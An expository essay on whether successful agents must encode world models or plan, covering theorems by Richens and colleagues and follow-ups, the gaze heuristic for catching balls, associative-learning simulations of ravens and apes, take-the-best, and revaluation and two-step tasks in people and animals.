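The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal. The robot must first press a red or a blue button, then push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times.

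The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it only has to go back to the door and choose the right button. The observer tries different values of *k* and notes which button the robot presses.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Perfect robot | Robot with *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue | either |
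| 7 | 62% | 38% | red | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red | red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. This estimate is approximate, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would give the same switch. With more pushes, the possible switching points are closer together, so the estimate is more precise.

The robot with a *δ* of 0.5 may press the worse button if that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At *k* = 6, for example, it may press red, because red's 35% chance is more than half of the better button's 65%. It could therefore first press red at *k* = 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

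Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The button press adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21, and a goal of depth 51 allows 25 pushes. To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations. With 25 values of *k* for each, that makes 50,000 goals. The observer needs only the robot's first action for each goal and does not have to see it push a door.

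Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to depth *n*, but the proof requires competence only at these either-or goals. This makes the theorem stronger, since it assumes less, but also less surprising. Each either-or goal in effect tests whether the agent knows how often something happens, so an agent that chooses correctly on enough of them must encode those frequencies in some form. An agent could be good at many everyday errands without being good at these goals. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also be enough to prove the result.

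### Immediate goals

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in one step. An observer can't use such an agent's policy to narrow down any transition probability.

Suppose the robot can push or kick the door, and the goal is for the door to be open at the next step. The robot only needs to know which action is more likely to work. If it pushes, we learn that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking, but not whether either works 90% of the time or 5%. Richens and colleagues prove the result using environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are.

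The theorem needs longer goals because the robot's choice between one opening and none on a single push shows only whether the door opens on more or less than half of pushes. When the goal counts openings over many pushes, the robot's choice depends on how likely an opening is.

### A test on agents that sometimes fail

The bound is useless if the agent fails completely at even one of the goals, because *δ* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues tested whether an observer could still recover a model from such an agent. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then applied a simplified version of the extraction procedure, which compares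 a run of successes with a run of failures.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10, 0.034 up to depth 50 and 0.031 up to depth 600. With 500 steps, the average error stayed above 0.15 at every depth. The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a probability estimated from 100 tries is typically off by a few hundredths.

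These agents were built to learn a transition model and use it to choose actions, although the extraction procedure had access only to the actions chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, even if the agent sometimes fails, but not that an agent trained without a model would encode one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that sees everything, which excludes many trained systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. The proof for agents that choose at random requires *δ* to be below one half. At one half, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue would qualify, because it succeeds half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, but its choices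 reveal nothing about the door.

Below that limit the observer can still recover the model, but with a weaker guarantee. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and a *δ* of 0.2, the bound for a deterministic agent is about 0.11. Cifuentes's bound for an agent that may randomise is about 0.21.

The result for hidden states is stranger. Suppose the robot can't see anything. It presses a button and then wanders at random. Since it can get anywhere and has no deadline, it will eventually push the door ten times by accident, and the door opens as often as it would for a robot that could see. If the blind robot presses the right button, it therefore has the same chance of success as any other, though it may never find out that it has reached the goal. To choose the right button, it still needs to know how often the door opens.

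Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If all states look the same and the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The blind robot example shows that these goals require little navigational skill, since the robot only has to judge which of two events is more likely.

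Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The goal "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" covers more than 16 million sequences of results, but a choice between two sequences, such as one opening or a run of failures, is enough to estimate the door's probability of opening. If a perfect robot prefers seven failures in a row to one opening, but prefers one opening to eight failures, that probability must be between about 0.188 and 0.203.

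*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case condition with a limit on average regret and allows random choices. Suppose a bet on one side wins 80% of the time and a bet on the other side wins 20% of the time. An agent that picks the worse side in 10% of cases wins 74% of its bets, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80 = 0.075. Conversely, an average regret of 0.075 on bets like this one means that the agent picks the worse side 10% of the time. Low average regret therefore implies that the agent rarely picks the worse side unless the two sides are nearly equally likely to win.

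For environments that the agent sees fully, Nayebi derives an upper bound on the average error of the recovered model. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the other is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink. The second part results from using a weaker assumption, since an agent with low average regret may still do badly on a few kinds of bet.

When some of the state is hidden, Nayebi uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Simple bets reveal little, because an agent should bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. To find the probability the agent assigns to the event, the observer offers it a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. The friend with the holiday ticket used the same method to find the utility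 of the dinner, but here it measures a prediction. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error (root mean square) is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

Nayebi also proves that agents sometimes need memory. Suppose a bell rings before half of a rat's visits to a fork. The food is on the left 90% of the time after a bell and 10% of the time otherwise. The fork always looks the same, so a rat that forgets the bell has to bet the same way on both kinds of visit. If it always bets on the left, its regret is 0 after a bell and about 0.89 without one, an average of about 0.44, and mixing its bets at random doesn't lower this average. A rat with lower average regret must remember something about the bell.

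But it only has to remember one fact, which it can then act on by following a rule such as "after a bell, go left". Nayebi states the general principle as "Necessity is task-relative", meaning that to succeed, an agent must keep the distinctions that its tasks test but needs no others. If the food were nearly always on the left, a rat that always bet on the left would have very low regret without any memory, like the controller in the cellar. Nayebi excludes such cases from the theorems by requiring a mixture of bets with different right answers.

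### What one goal reveals

Trained heuristics often serve only one or a few goals, so the theorems about many goals may not apply to them. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. The observer starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely. For a very broad class of rewards, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer *n* log₂ *m* bits, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions.

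The proof groups all possible environments by which policy is optimal in them. Each policy has one group, and the groups are equally large. A single fork with two arms allows two policies, so learning that "left" is optimal gives one bit of information about the environment. The habit rat encodes that bit. An observer who knows that the rat always does what is best for it can conclude that left is better than right, but not that there is food on the left or water on the right.

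With 20 states and 5 actions, a deterministic policy provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information. A full model of that environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible results, and the last probability follows from the other 19. The policy thus provides about one bit for every 41 numbers in the model. Choosing a different reward cannot raise this ratio much, because about 46 bits are enough to identify any deterministic policy of this kind.

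An agent that handles the 50,000 either-or goals can reveal far more. Its switching point for each transition can take 26 values and so provide up to 4.7 bits, which means its choices can carry up to 9,400 bits about the 2,000 transitions.

Whether an agent has one goal or many depends partly on how we describe it. We could say that the rule rat has two goals, food when hungry and water when full, or that it has the single goal of staying alive and that hunger is part of its state. On the second description, a policy for one goal can encode a lot if the agent faces many states, but it still encodes only which action is best in each state. That is usually not enough to predict what any action would do.

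*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* does not establish how much a nearly optimal policy reveals about its environment, and most trained heuristics are nearly optimal at best. Its figures cover only the information in the agent's choices. An agent with one goal might contain a detailed model that researchers could find only by examining its internals.

### From encoding a model to using one

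Richens and colleagues say they prove that a successful agent's policy encodes a world model, which we can extract. They explicitly don't conclude that the agent plans, because the proof leaves open whether the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

A counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an engineer calculates the right button for each of the 50,000 either-or goals, stores the answers in a table, and gives the table to a robot along with fixed rules for getting from place to place. The robot looks up each goal and follows the rules to press the right button. An observer can extract the same transition probabilities from this robot as from a planner, with the same error. But the robot predicts nothing when it acts, so it doesn't plan under either the strict or the functional definition. The engineer did the predicting beforehand, and the observer reconstructs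 her model from the answers she stored.

If somebody oiled the door and told both robots that it now opened on 95% of pushes, the planner could update all its choices involving the door by changing one number in its model, but the table robot would need new entries for every goal that involved the door. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these robots because it assumes that the transition probabilities never change. It does cover changes in the goal, so an agent that meets its conditions would pass a revaluation test in which only the goal changed. Richens and colleagues mention an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. But even a causal model could be spread across stored responses, provided that they covered all the changes.

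The agents in these theorems can still reasonably be called model-based. Their policies contain the information needed to simulate the environment, and Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. The table robot is also unrealistic. An environment with only two states and two actions already has 48 possible sub-goals and 2,304 sequences of two, and joining any selection of these sequences with "or" makes another goal. Many of these goals are equivalent, but storing a separate answer for each distinct one would still be infeasible. As with the maze described by ten yes-or-no facts, an agent that does well on nearly all of them is probably using something more compact than a list, and a transition model is an obvious candidate.

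That argument isn't part of the theorem, and it is weaker for an agent that is competent only at a limited set of goals. An agent can also use a compact model without planning. A network might convert the door's probability directly into a button press, much as a person who knows a coin is biased towards heads calls heads without imagining the toss.

However, the label "model-based" loses much of its use if it applies to every successful policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Zhu also separates knowledge of the world from how an agent uses it, whether to plan, to train on simulated experience or to act through a learned policy. If we called all three uses "model-based", we would need another term for agents that consult a model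 before they act.

It seems clearer to say that an agent meeting the theorem's conditions has at least an implicit world model, and to leave open whether it plans. This affects Richens and colleagues' conclusion that general agents can't avoid learning a model and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. An engineer may still prefer a model-free method because she doesn't have to design or train a separate model, even if the trained agent encodes one.

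The same applies to an agent made up of trained heuristics. Richens and colleagues accept that people often handle new tasks with fast heuristics rather than deliberate planning. If a person's heuristics worked for a wide enough range of long-term goals, the theorem would imply that the heuristics together encoded a model of the person's environment, but not that the person had ever planned with it.

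Similarly, a policy can encode the information needed for utility estimates without the agent storing or computing any. The agents in the main theorem receive no rewards, and they either reach a goal or don't. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the value of pressing a button is the chance of success after pressing it. An observer who has extracted the transition probabilities can calculate this value for any goal. But the agent only has to press the button with the higher value, and the table robot does so without storing or computing either value. These theorems therefore don't support the informal argument that capable agents must become explicit maximisers.

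## Simulations in which simple rules match planners

Simulations can show what an agent can do without looking ahead, because the programmer knows exactly what the agent contains. If a simulated agent has no way of predicting outcomes and still behaves like an animal that seems to plan, then the behaviour doesn't require planning. The best-known example is a rule for catching a ball.

### Catching a fly ball

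In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a baseball outfielder can reach a high ball in time without predicting its path. She only has to watch the angle between the ground and her line of sight to the ball, and run so that the tangent of this angle (the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her) rises at a constant rate.

Suppose the batter hits the ball towards her at 20 metres per second upwards and 10 metres per second horizontally. If we take gravity as 10 m/s² and ignore the air, the ball is 15 m high after one second, 20 m after two and 15 m after three. It lands after four seconds, 40 m from the batter. Three fielders would see the tangent change as follows:

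| Time | Stands 30 m from the batter | Stands 50 m from the batter | Starts at 50 m, runs in at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 2 s | 2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 3 s | ball directly overhead | 0.75 | 1.2 |

A running fielder meets the ball if she sees the tangent of its elevation angle rise at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, she is too close to the batter and backs away. If it slows down, she is too far away and runs in. She can therefore correct her speed without knowing where the ball will land.

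The rule works because the horizontal distance between fielder and ball equals the ball's height divided by the tangent. When the ball lands, its height is zero but the tangent is not, so the distance must also be zero. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) proves the result for an ideal flight and shows that the rule also adapts to horizontal disturbances such as air resistance. The fielder must still be fast enough to keep the tangent on course.

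Popular accounts call this the gaze heuristic and often describe the fielder as keeping the angle itself constant. That would also bring her to the ball, since her distance from it would shrink in proportion to its height, but it can require her to run impossibly fast. If the fielder in the last column held the angle constant after two seconds, she would have to run backwards at 10 m/s and then forwards at up to 15 m/s, faster than any sprinter.

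For a ball hit to one side, the fielder also needs a rule for direction. She might keep the ball on a constant compass bearing, or run so that its image moves in a straight line. In *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes combined a rule for the angle with one for how fast the fielder turns to follow the ball. Their simulated fielder ran paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

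*How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* reports footage from small cameras fixed to the heads of two dogs. The dogs ran so that the Frisbee's image moved in a straight line at a steady speed. When the Frisbee swerved sharply, they kept its image on the old line until they apparently no longer could, then started a new one. This looks like a simple rule restarting, although a dog that predicted the landing point would also have to revise its prediction after a swerve.

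Dogs can anticipate, at least when they are only watching. In *Dogs accurately track a moving object on a screen*, dogs watched a video of people throwing a Frisbee, and with experience they began to look at the catcher before the Frisbee arrived. When the researchers first froze the video, two dogs still shifted their gaze to the next player.

### Changing gravity

In ordinary catches, a fielder who follows the rule takes nearly the same path as one who keeps predicting the landing point, so the two are hard to tell apart. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) separated them by changing gravity in virtual reality. The rule uses only angles, while their predictive model also uses the ball's real size and the strength of gravity to estimate where the ball will land and how much time is left. A fielder who relies on this model and expects normal gravity should therefore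 misjudge the flight when gravity is stronger or weaker.

Eleven people ran to catch virtual footballs under gravity that was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. Their paths changed with gravity. The predictive model reproduced these changes when it used a weighted average of Earth's gravity and the simulated gravity, with about a fifth of the weight on Earth's. A simulated fielder that followed the rule did not reproduce them, even with extra adjustable parameters.

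This is good evidence that people use some prediction, but the set-up encouraged it. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and nobody told the participants whether they had reached the right spot. The rule also accounted for at least 94% of the variation in average running speed, compared with about 98% for the predictive model.

Even if the predictive model is right, the fielder isn't planning in the sense of comparing possible courses of action. In that model, the fielder estimates the distance to the landing point and the time left, divides the distance by the time to get a running speed, and repeats this while moving.

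People seem to know more about a fly ball than the rule provides. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that the rule doesn't explain how people judge whether they can catch a ball.

### When an ideal planner follows the rule

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) simulates a fielder that plans using an internal model of the ball's flight and its own movement. At each step, the fielder looks for the sequence of movements with the lowest expected cost, makes the first movement, observes the result and plans again. The cost includes the final distance from the ball, the fielder's uncertainty and the energy it uses. The fielder can sprint as fast as Usain Bolt, but it runs more slowly backwards and sees the ball less clearly when it isn't looking straight at it.

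In one test, the ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the fielder started about 6 m from the landing point, as in an earlier experiment with people. The planner kept the fielder's gaze on the ball throughout and moved the fielder along a curve. The tangent rose steadily, and the bearing stayed constant to within five degrees. The path fitted all four catching rules in the literature about as precisely as people's paths do, although nobody had programmed any of the rules into the planner. Belousov and colleagues explain that long-range predictions from an unreliable model are little better than guesses, so the best plan is to keep reacting to what the fielder sees.

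The rules failed when the ball flew so far over the fielder's head that the fielder couldn't reach it by running backwards or sideways. The planner turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and looked round again near the landing point. Good outfielders do this too, but a fielder who relies on the rules alone can't, because they require her to keep watching the ball.

Belousov and colleagues then varied how unpredictable the ball's flight was and how long the fielder took to react. When the flight was predictable and reactions were slow, the planner relied entirely on its prediction. When the flight was less predictable, it switched several times between running and looking. When the flight was very unpredictable and reactions were slow, it missed the ball. An outfielder with three seconds to act can ignore a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, but the catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction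 of a second and has to predict.

The best way to pursue a target also depends on how much effort, delay and closeness to the target count. For a target that moves at a constant velocity, *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives best strategies that range from heading straight for the predicted position to chasing the current one.

Belousov and colleagues' planner produces the same steady angles and curved paths as fielders do, but with a great deal of calculation. The angles and paths are therefore weak evidence of how fielders decide where to run, though many people had taken them as evidence that fielders avoid complicated calculations. The planner's success isn't evidence that people plan either, because it may only describe people as if they planned.

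### Which method catches more balls

Höfer and colleagues tested several versions of the rule against controllers that predict the landing point, including Belousov and colleagues' planner. Without disturbances, all the sensible versions of both methods caught the ball. When the simulation included air resistance but the predictive controllers' model did not, those controllers sent the fielder to the wrong place, while the rule still worked. Strong random noise, applied simultaneously to the ball's flight and the fielder's senses and movements, hurt the rule more than the predictive controllers. When all these disturbances were combined, both methods did about equally badly.

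This seems to conflict with Belousov and colleagues' finding that an unpredictable ball favours reacting over predicting. The likely explanation is that they compared noise in the ball's flight with noise in the fielder's eyesight. If the flight is erratic but the fielder sees well, she gains more from looking again than from predicting. If she sees the ball poorly, a model helps her combine many unreliable glimpses.

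Höfer and colleagues also showed that training can produce the rule. They used an evolutionary method to adjust a simple controller that turned the image from a simulated camera into running movements. The method scored each candidate controller mainly by its final distance from the ball, and it arrived at a policy equivalent to Chapman's rule.

The controller's behaviour bears on whether long-term optimisation needs explicit utility estimates. It makes many small adjustments that bring a benefit only when the ball lands, yet neither its training nor the finished policy includes an estimate of how good each intermediate position is. However, the researchers made the task easier by leaving out random noise and allowing only linear policies, and it lasts only a few seconds, which is short for long-term optimisation.

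### Ravens and apes that keep tools

Choosing a tool for tomorrow looks more like planning than chasing a ball does. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) describes and simulates two well-known experiments on such choices.

In the first, published in 2006, Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. The ape returned an hour later, or fourteen hours later in one test, and could get the food if it had brought back the right tool. The apes chose the right tool much more often than the 25% expected by chance.

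Kabadayi and Osvath published a similar study of ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to put a stone into an apparatus or give a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. They chose the right object even when they had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours to use it. They also tended to choose it over a small piece of food they could eat at once. Both teams concluded that their animals had planned.

Lind's simulated animals can't imagine the future. They store a value for each action in a given situation, as the cacher at the fork does, and a value for each thing they see. After an action, both values move a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever comes next.

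In the model, a raven that uses a stone at the apparatus gets food with an inborn value of 6. After the first success, the sight of the apparatus is worth 1.2 to the raven, and further successes raise this towards 6. Because taking the stone leads to the apparatus, the value of taking the stone also approaches 6 with enough training. The small piece of food is worth only 2. At those values, the model's choice rule makes the raven about 55 times as likely to take the stone as the food, so it usually gives up a small immediate reward for a larger later one without representing the future.

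Lind ran each simulation with 500 animals and followed the training and tests of the original studies. The simulated animals preferred the useful objects, and the ravens did better than the apes, as in reality. Lind's explanation is that the ravens trained for longer and had learned from experience that the other objects were useless. The match wasn't perfect, since real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, for example.

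In Lind's model, the values stored for objects connect a choice with its later reward. When Lind removed these and kept only the values of actions, the simulation failed. Taking the stone brings no food straight away, so the value of taking it never grew, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small reward. The successful simulation shows that an animal could pass these tests without planning, but it doesn't show that an animal could pass them without value estimates.

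For the simulation, Lind assumed that the animals could already handle objects and find their way between rooms, and that they had no initial preference for any object. Kabadayi and Osvath hadn't measured how much the ravens preferred the better food, so Lind chose the values 6 and 2. He also had to guess how much experience the ravens had with the useless objects. He assumed that learned values last overnight, which seems safe, since a trained dog still remembers its tricks the next day.

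The experimenters in both studies also kept rewarding correct choices during nearly all the tests. The animals could continue learning which object led to a reward, so their later choices are weaker evidence of planning than their first ones.

### The case for planning

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. In their last test, apes trained with a hook got food for bringing it back, but no longer had to use it. They brought it back only 2 times out of 16. If the value of the hook had come from training alone, these apes should have picked it up more often. Mulcahy and Call took the apes' better performance in the other tests as a sign that they had chosen the tool with its use in mind.

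Lind's simulation fits this test worst. He replies that the connection between hook and food was unclear to the apes, and that the fit would improve if the simulation penalised carrying things more heavily. Changing the penalty afterwards to fit one result isn't very convincing. But the result is weak evidence, because it comes from very few apes and some of them never attempted the task.

Osvath and Kabadayi answered earlier critics by defining flexible planning as deciding about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition. It doesn't meet the functional definition that Bush and colleagues use, because the simulated animals never form a sequence of future actions and evaluate it. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "planning" means, but whether ravens do more than Lind's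 model is a factual question.

Other evidence suggests that birds do more than learn associations. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* mentions chicks that can find their way around a barrier without previous experience, though it treats the debate about ravens as unresolved. Lind accepts that his model doesn't yet cover food-storing birds such as scrub jays, which some researchers think anticipate future needs.

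Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out as a complete explanation of the two experiments. A matching simulation can't support a stronger conclusion, because it shows only that the behaviour doesn't require planning. A raven might still plan, just as Belousov and colleagues' fielder used planning to make catches that a simple rule could have made.

We already know that most animals can learn by association, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before explaining their behaviour by planning instead. But an animal could have both abilities, so this doesn't show that planning is absent. Experimenters can learn more by testing animals on a change that their training didn't cover, as laboratory tests of planning and habit do.

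### Take-the-best

Another well-known heuristic, take-the-best, applies to single judgements, so the alternative is to weigh all the evidence, not to plan. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities has more people and knows three facts, or cues, about each.

| Cue | How often the city with it is larger, if only one city has it | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 80% | yes | no |
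| Team in the top football division | 70% | no | yes |
| University | 70% | no | yes |

Under take-the-best, she checks the cues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities. Only A is a state capital, so she chooses A and ignores the football team and the university. If both cities had been capitals, she would have checked for a football team next.

This could be a mistake. The first cue favours A by 4 to 1, and each of the others favours B by 7 to 3. If the cues are independent, the odds in favour of B are (7/3 × 7/3) / 4, or about 1.4 to 1, so B has a 58% chance of being the larger city. But football teams and universities often go together. If the cities with a team were exactly those with a university, the third cue would add nothing, and A would have a 63% chance of being the larger city. Someone who treated the cues as independent would then wrongly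 choose B.

Ignoring information can also improve accuracy when data are scarce. Suppose she learned the reliability of each cue from ten pairs of cities. A cue that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of being right in five or fewer of those pairs, which would make it look useless, and a 15% chance of being right in nine or more. These chance errors affect the judgements of a method that gives each cue a precise weight, and such a method needs still more data to estimate how the cues overlap. Take-the-best is less exposed to error because it uses only the order of the cues, though she may get that wrong too.

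Gigerenzer objects that Simon's idea of settling for a good enough answer wrongly implies that more calculation would always give a better one. Höfer and colleagues note that statistical learning theory supports Gigerenzer when uncertainty is high and data are scarce. The theory also predicts that a rule too simple for its task will make systematic mistakes. Someone with thousands of pairs of cities to learn from could accurately estimate how reliable the cues are and how much they overlap, and weighing all three cues would usually be at least as good as stopping at the first.

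## Behavioural experiments on planning in people and animals

A raven that keeps a tool for later may be planning, or it may be repeating what its training rewarded. Revaluation tests can help distinguish these possibilities. In the traditional test, outcome devaluation, psychologists make one of the rewards less desirable after training.

### Outcome devaluation

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. A rat is trained to press two levers that deliver food pellets of different flavours. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, so the rat no longer wants it. The rat then returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing. If it presses the lever for the spoiled flavour less than the other, it must know which food each lever brings. The experimenter compares two levers because a rat that feels unwell, or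 notices that no food is coming, might press both less.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a single lever for food. Adams then paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. The usual explanation is that rats rely on a model early in training, when their cached values are still inaccurate, and shift to the cached values as these improve. But the rats that kept pressing might equally have learned only a tendency to press, without storing any value for it.

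Dolan and Dayan note that habits form most readily when animals train for a long time with one action and one outcome on an interval schedule, where a press brings food only if enough time has passed since the last reward. Pressing twice as fast then brings hardly any more food, so the animal sees little connection between how much it presses and how much it eats.

The behaviour of the moderately trained rats is good evidence of a model, because they had never pressed the lever for food that made them ill and so couldn't have learned a rule for that case. But the model may be very small, since a rat can pass this test if it knows what the lever brings and how much it wants that food now. The test doesn't show that rats can think several steps ahead.

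Dolan and Dayan also describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that found the same shift in people. After a little training, people responded less for a food they no longer wanted, but after extensive training they didn't. But in 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce inflexible habits in people through long training, including two attempts to replicate the original result.

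People do seem to form habits in other settings. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people, after nine trips, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. Devaluation experiments may therefore have failed to show habits in people because the training was too short or the test made them stop and think. Still, these failures make it risky to assume that findings from overtrained rats apply to people who have practised a laboratory task.

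### The two-step task

An experimenter can usually spoil a food only once per animal, which gives little data. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test many times with each person. In each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a screen of one colour, say green, 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time. These chances are reversed for B. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The 70% and 30% chances stay fixed, but the chances of a payout change gradually, so the person has to keep learning.

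Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose a woman chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. If she plans, she now values the blue screen more, and since B leads there more often, she switches to B. If she caches values, the win raises the value of A, so she chooses A again.

For example, suppose every value starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after a win or towards 0 after a loss. The win raises the planner's value for the blue screen to 0.6. For the planner, choosing A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and choosing B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The cacher's value for A rises to 0.6 and its value for B stays at 0.5.

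| After choosing A | Planner's values (A, B) | Planner's next choice | Cacher's values (A, B) | Cacher's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (common), win | 0.57, 0.53 | A | 0.6, 0.5 | A |
| Green (common), loss | 0.43, 0.47 | B | 0.4, 0.5 | B |
| Blue (rare), win | 0.53, 0.57 | B | 0.6, 0.5 | A |
| Blue (rare), loss | 0.47, 0.43 | A | 0.4, 0.5 | B |

An agent that relies on cached values repeats its choice after any win and switches after any loss. An agent that plans does the same after a common transition but the opposite after a rare one.

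Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as caching predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. The effect of winning was clear in 14 people, the dependence on the transition was clear in 10, and both were clear in 7.

Daw and colleagues also fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the planner's and the cacher's values. The median weights were 39% for planning and 61% for caching. With the numbers above, someone with these weights would prefer A to B by about 0.08 after a win on the green screen and about 0.05 after a win on the blue one. The mixed model fitted better overall than planning or caching alone, though people varied a good deal.

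It is a little surprising that people planned at all in this task, because planning gives no advantage over caching. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials, the best cacher on 55.8%, and an agent that chose at random on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage. With 70% and 30% transitions and modest differences between reward probabilities, outcomes depend so much on luck that a better strategy hardly helps. The task can therefore show that people are able to plan, but it is a poor guide to how much they plan when planning would help them more. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the demands of the environment, and concluded that those demands do guide the balance between planning and caching.

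### Rules that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues raised the more serious problem that an agent can show the planner's pattern without predicting anything. They studied a simplified version of the task that might suit animals, which often give up on a complicated strategy if it gains them little. The common transition happens 80% of the time, and each screen has a single action. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every so often.

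Now consider an agent that follows four rules:

- After a win on green, choose A.
- After a loss on green, choose B.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After a loss on blue, choose A.

These rules make the same choices as the planner in the table above, but none of them includes where A or B leads. They work because a win on blue suggests that blue is currently the better screen, and B is usually the right choice when blue is better. Akam and colleagues showed that a model-free learner acquires these rules if it treats the four possible results of the last trial as four different situations. The agent is then like the rule rat at the fork, except that it responds to the last trial's result instead of hunger or fullness.

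The rules also work well. Whichever screen the agent has just seen, the rules lead it to the right symbol if that screen behaved typically, which happens 80% of the time. The right symbol wins on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials and the wrong one on 32%. Apart from the trials just after a swap, the agent therefore wins 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32%, or about 61%, of the time. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best ordinary cacher won on 59% of trials and the best planner on 65%. An agent that already has the four rules therefore does better than the ordinary cacher, which keeps updating its value estimates, without needing any value estimates itself.

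An experimenter can still distinguish this agent from a planner by looking at trials before the last one. Suppose two wins on blue are followed by one loss there. The four rules depend only on the last trial, so the agent picks A. A planner usually still favours blue after two wins and one loss, so it picks B.

But Akam and colleagues' latent-state agent, which is only slightly more complex, also passes this test. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is better. If it starts undecided, one win on blue makes it 80% confident in blue, because a win there is four times as likely when blue is the better screen. A second win raises this to about 94%, and a loss brings it back to 80%. These figures ignore the small chance that the screens swap between trials. The agent then applies a fixed rule, "if blue is better, choose B". It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very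 similar.

The latent-state agent represents which screen is better but not where A and B lead, so it has no world model. It also doesn't plan under either the strict or the functional definition, because it never evaluates a possible course of action.

Akam and colleagues fitted models of the latent-state agent and the planner to both agents' simulated choices. Each agent's own model fitted its choices best, so they could tell the two apart. This method only works if the researcher includes the right models in the comparison. Someone who compared only a planner and an ordinary cacher would conclude that the latent-state agent was planning.

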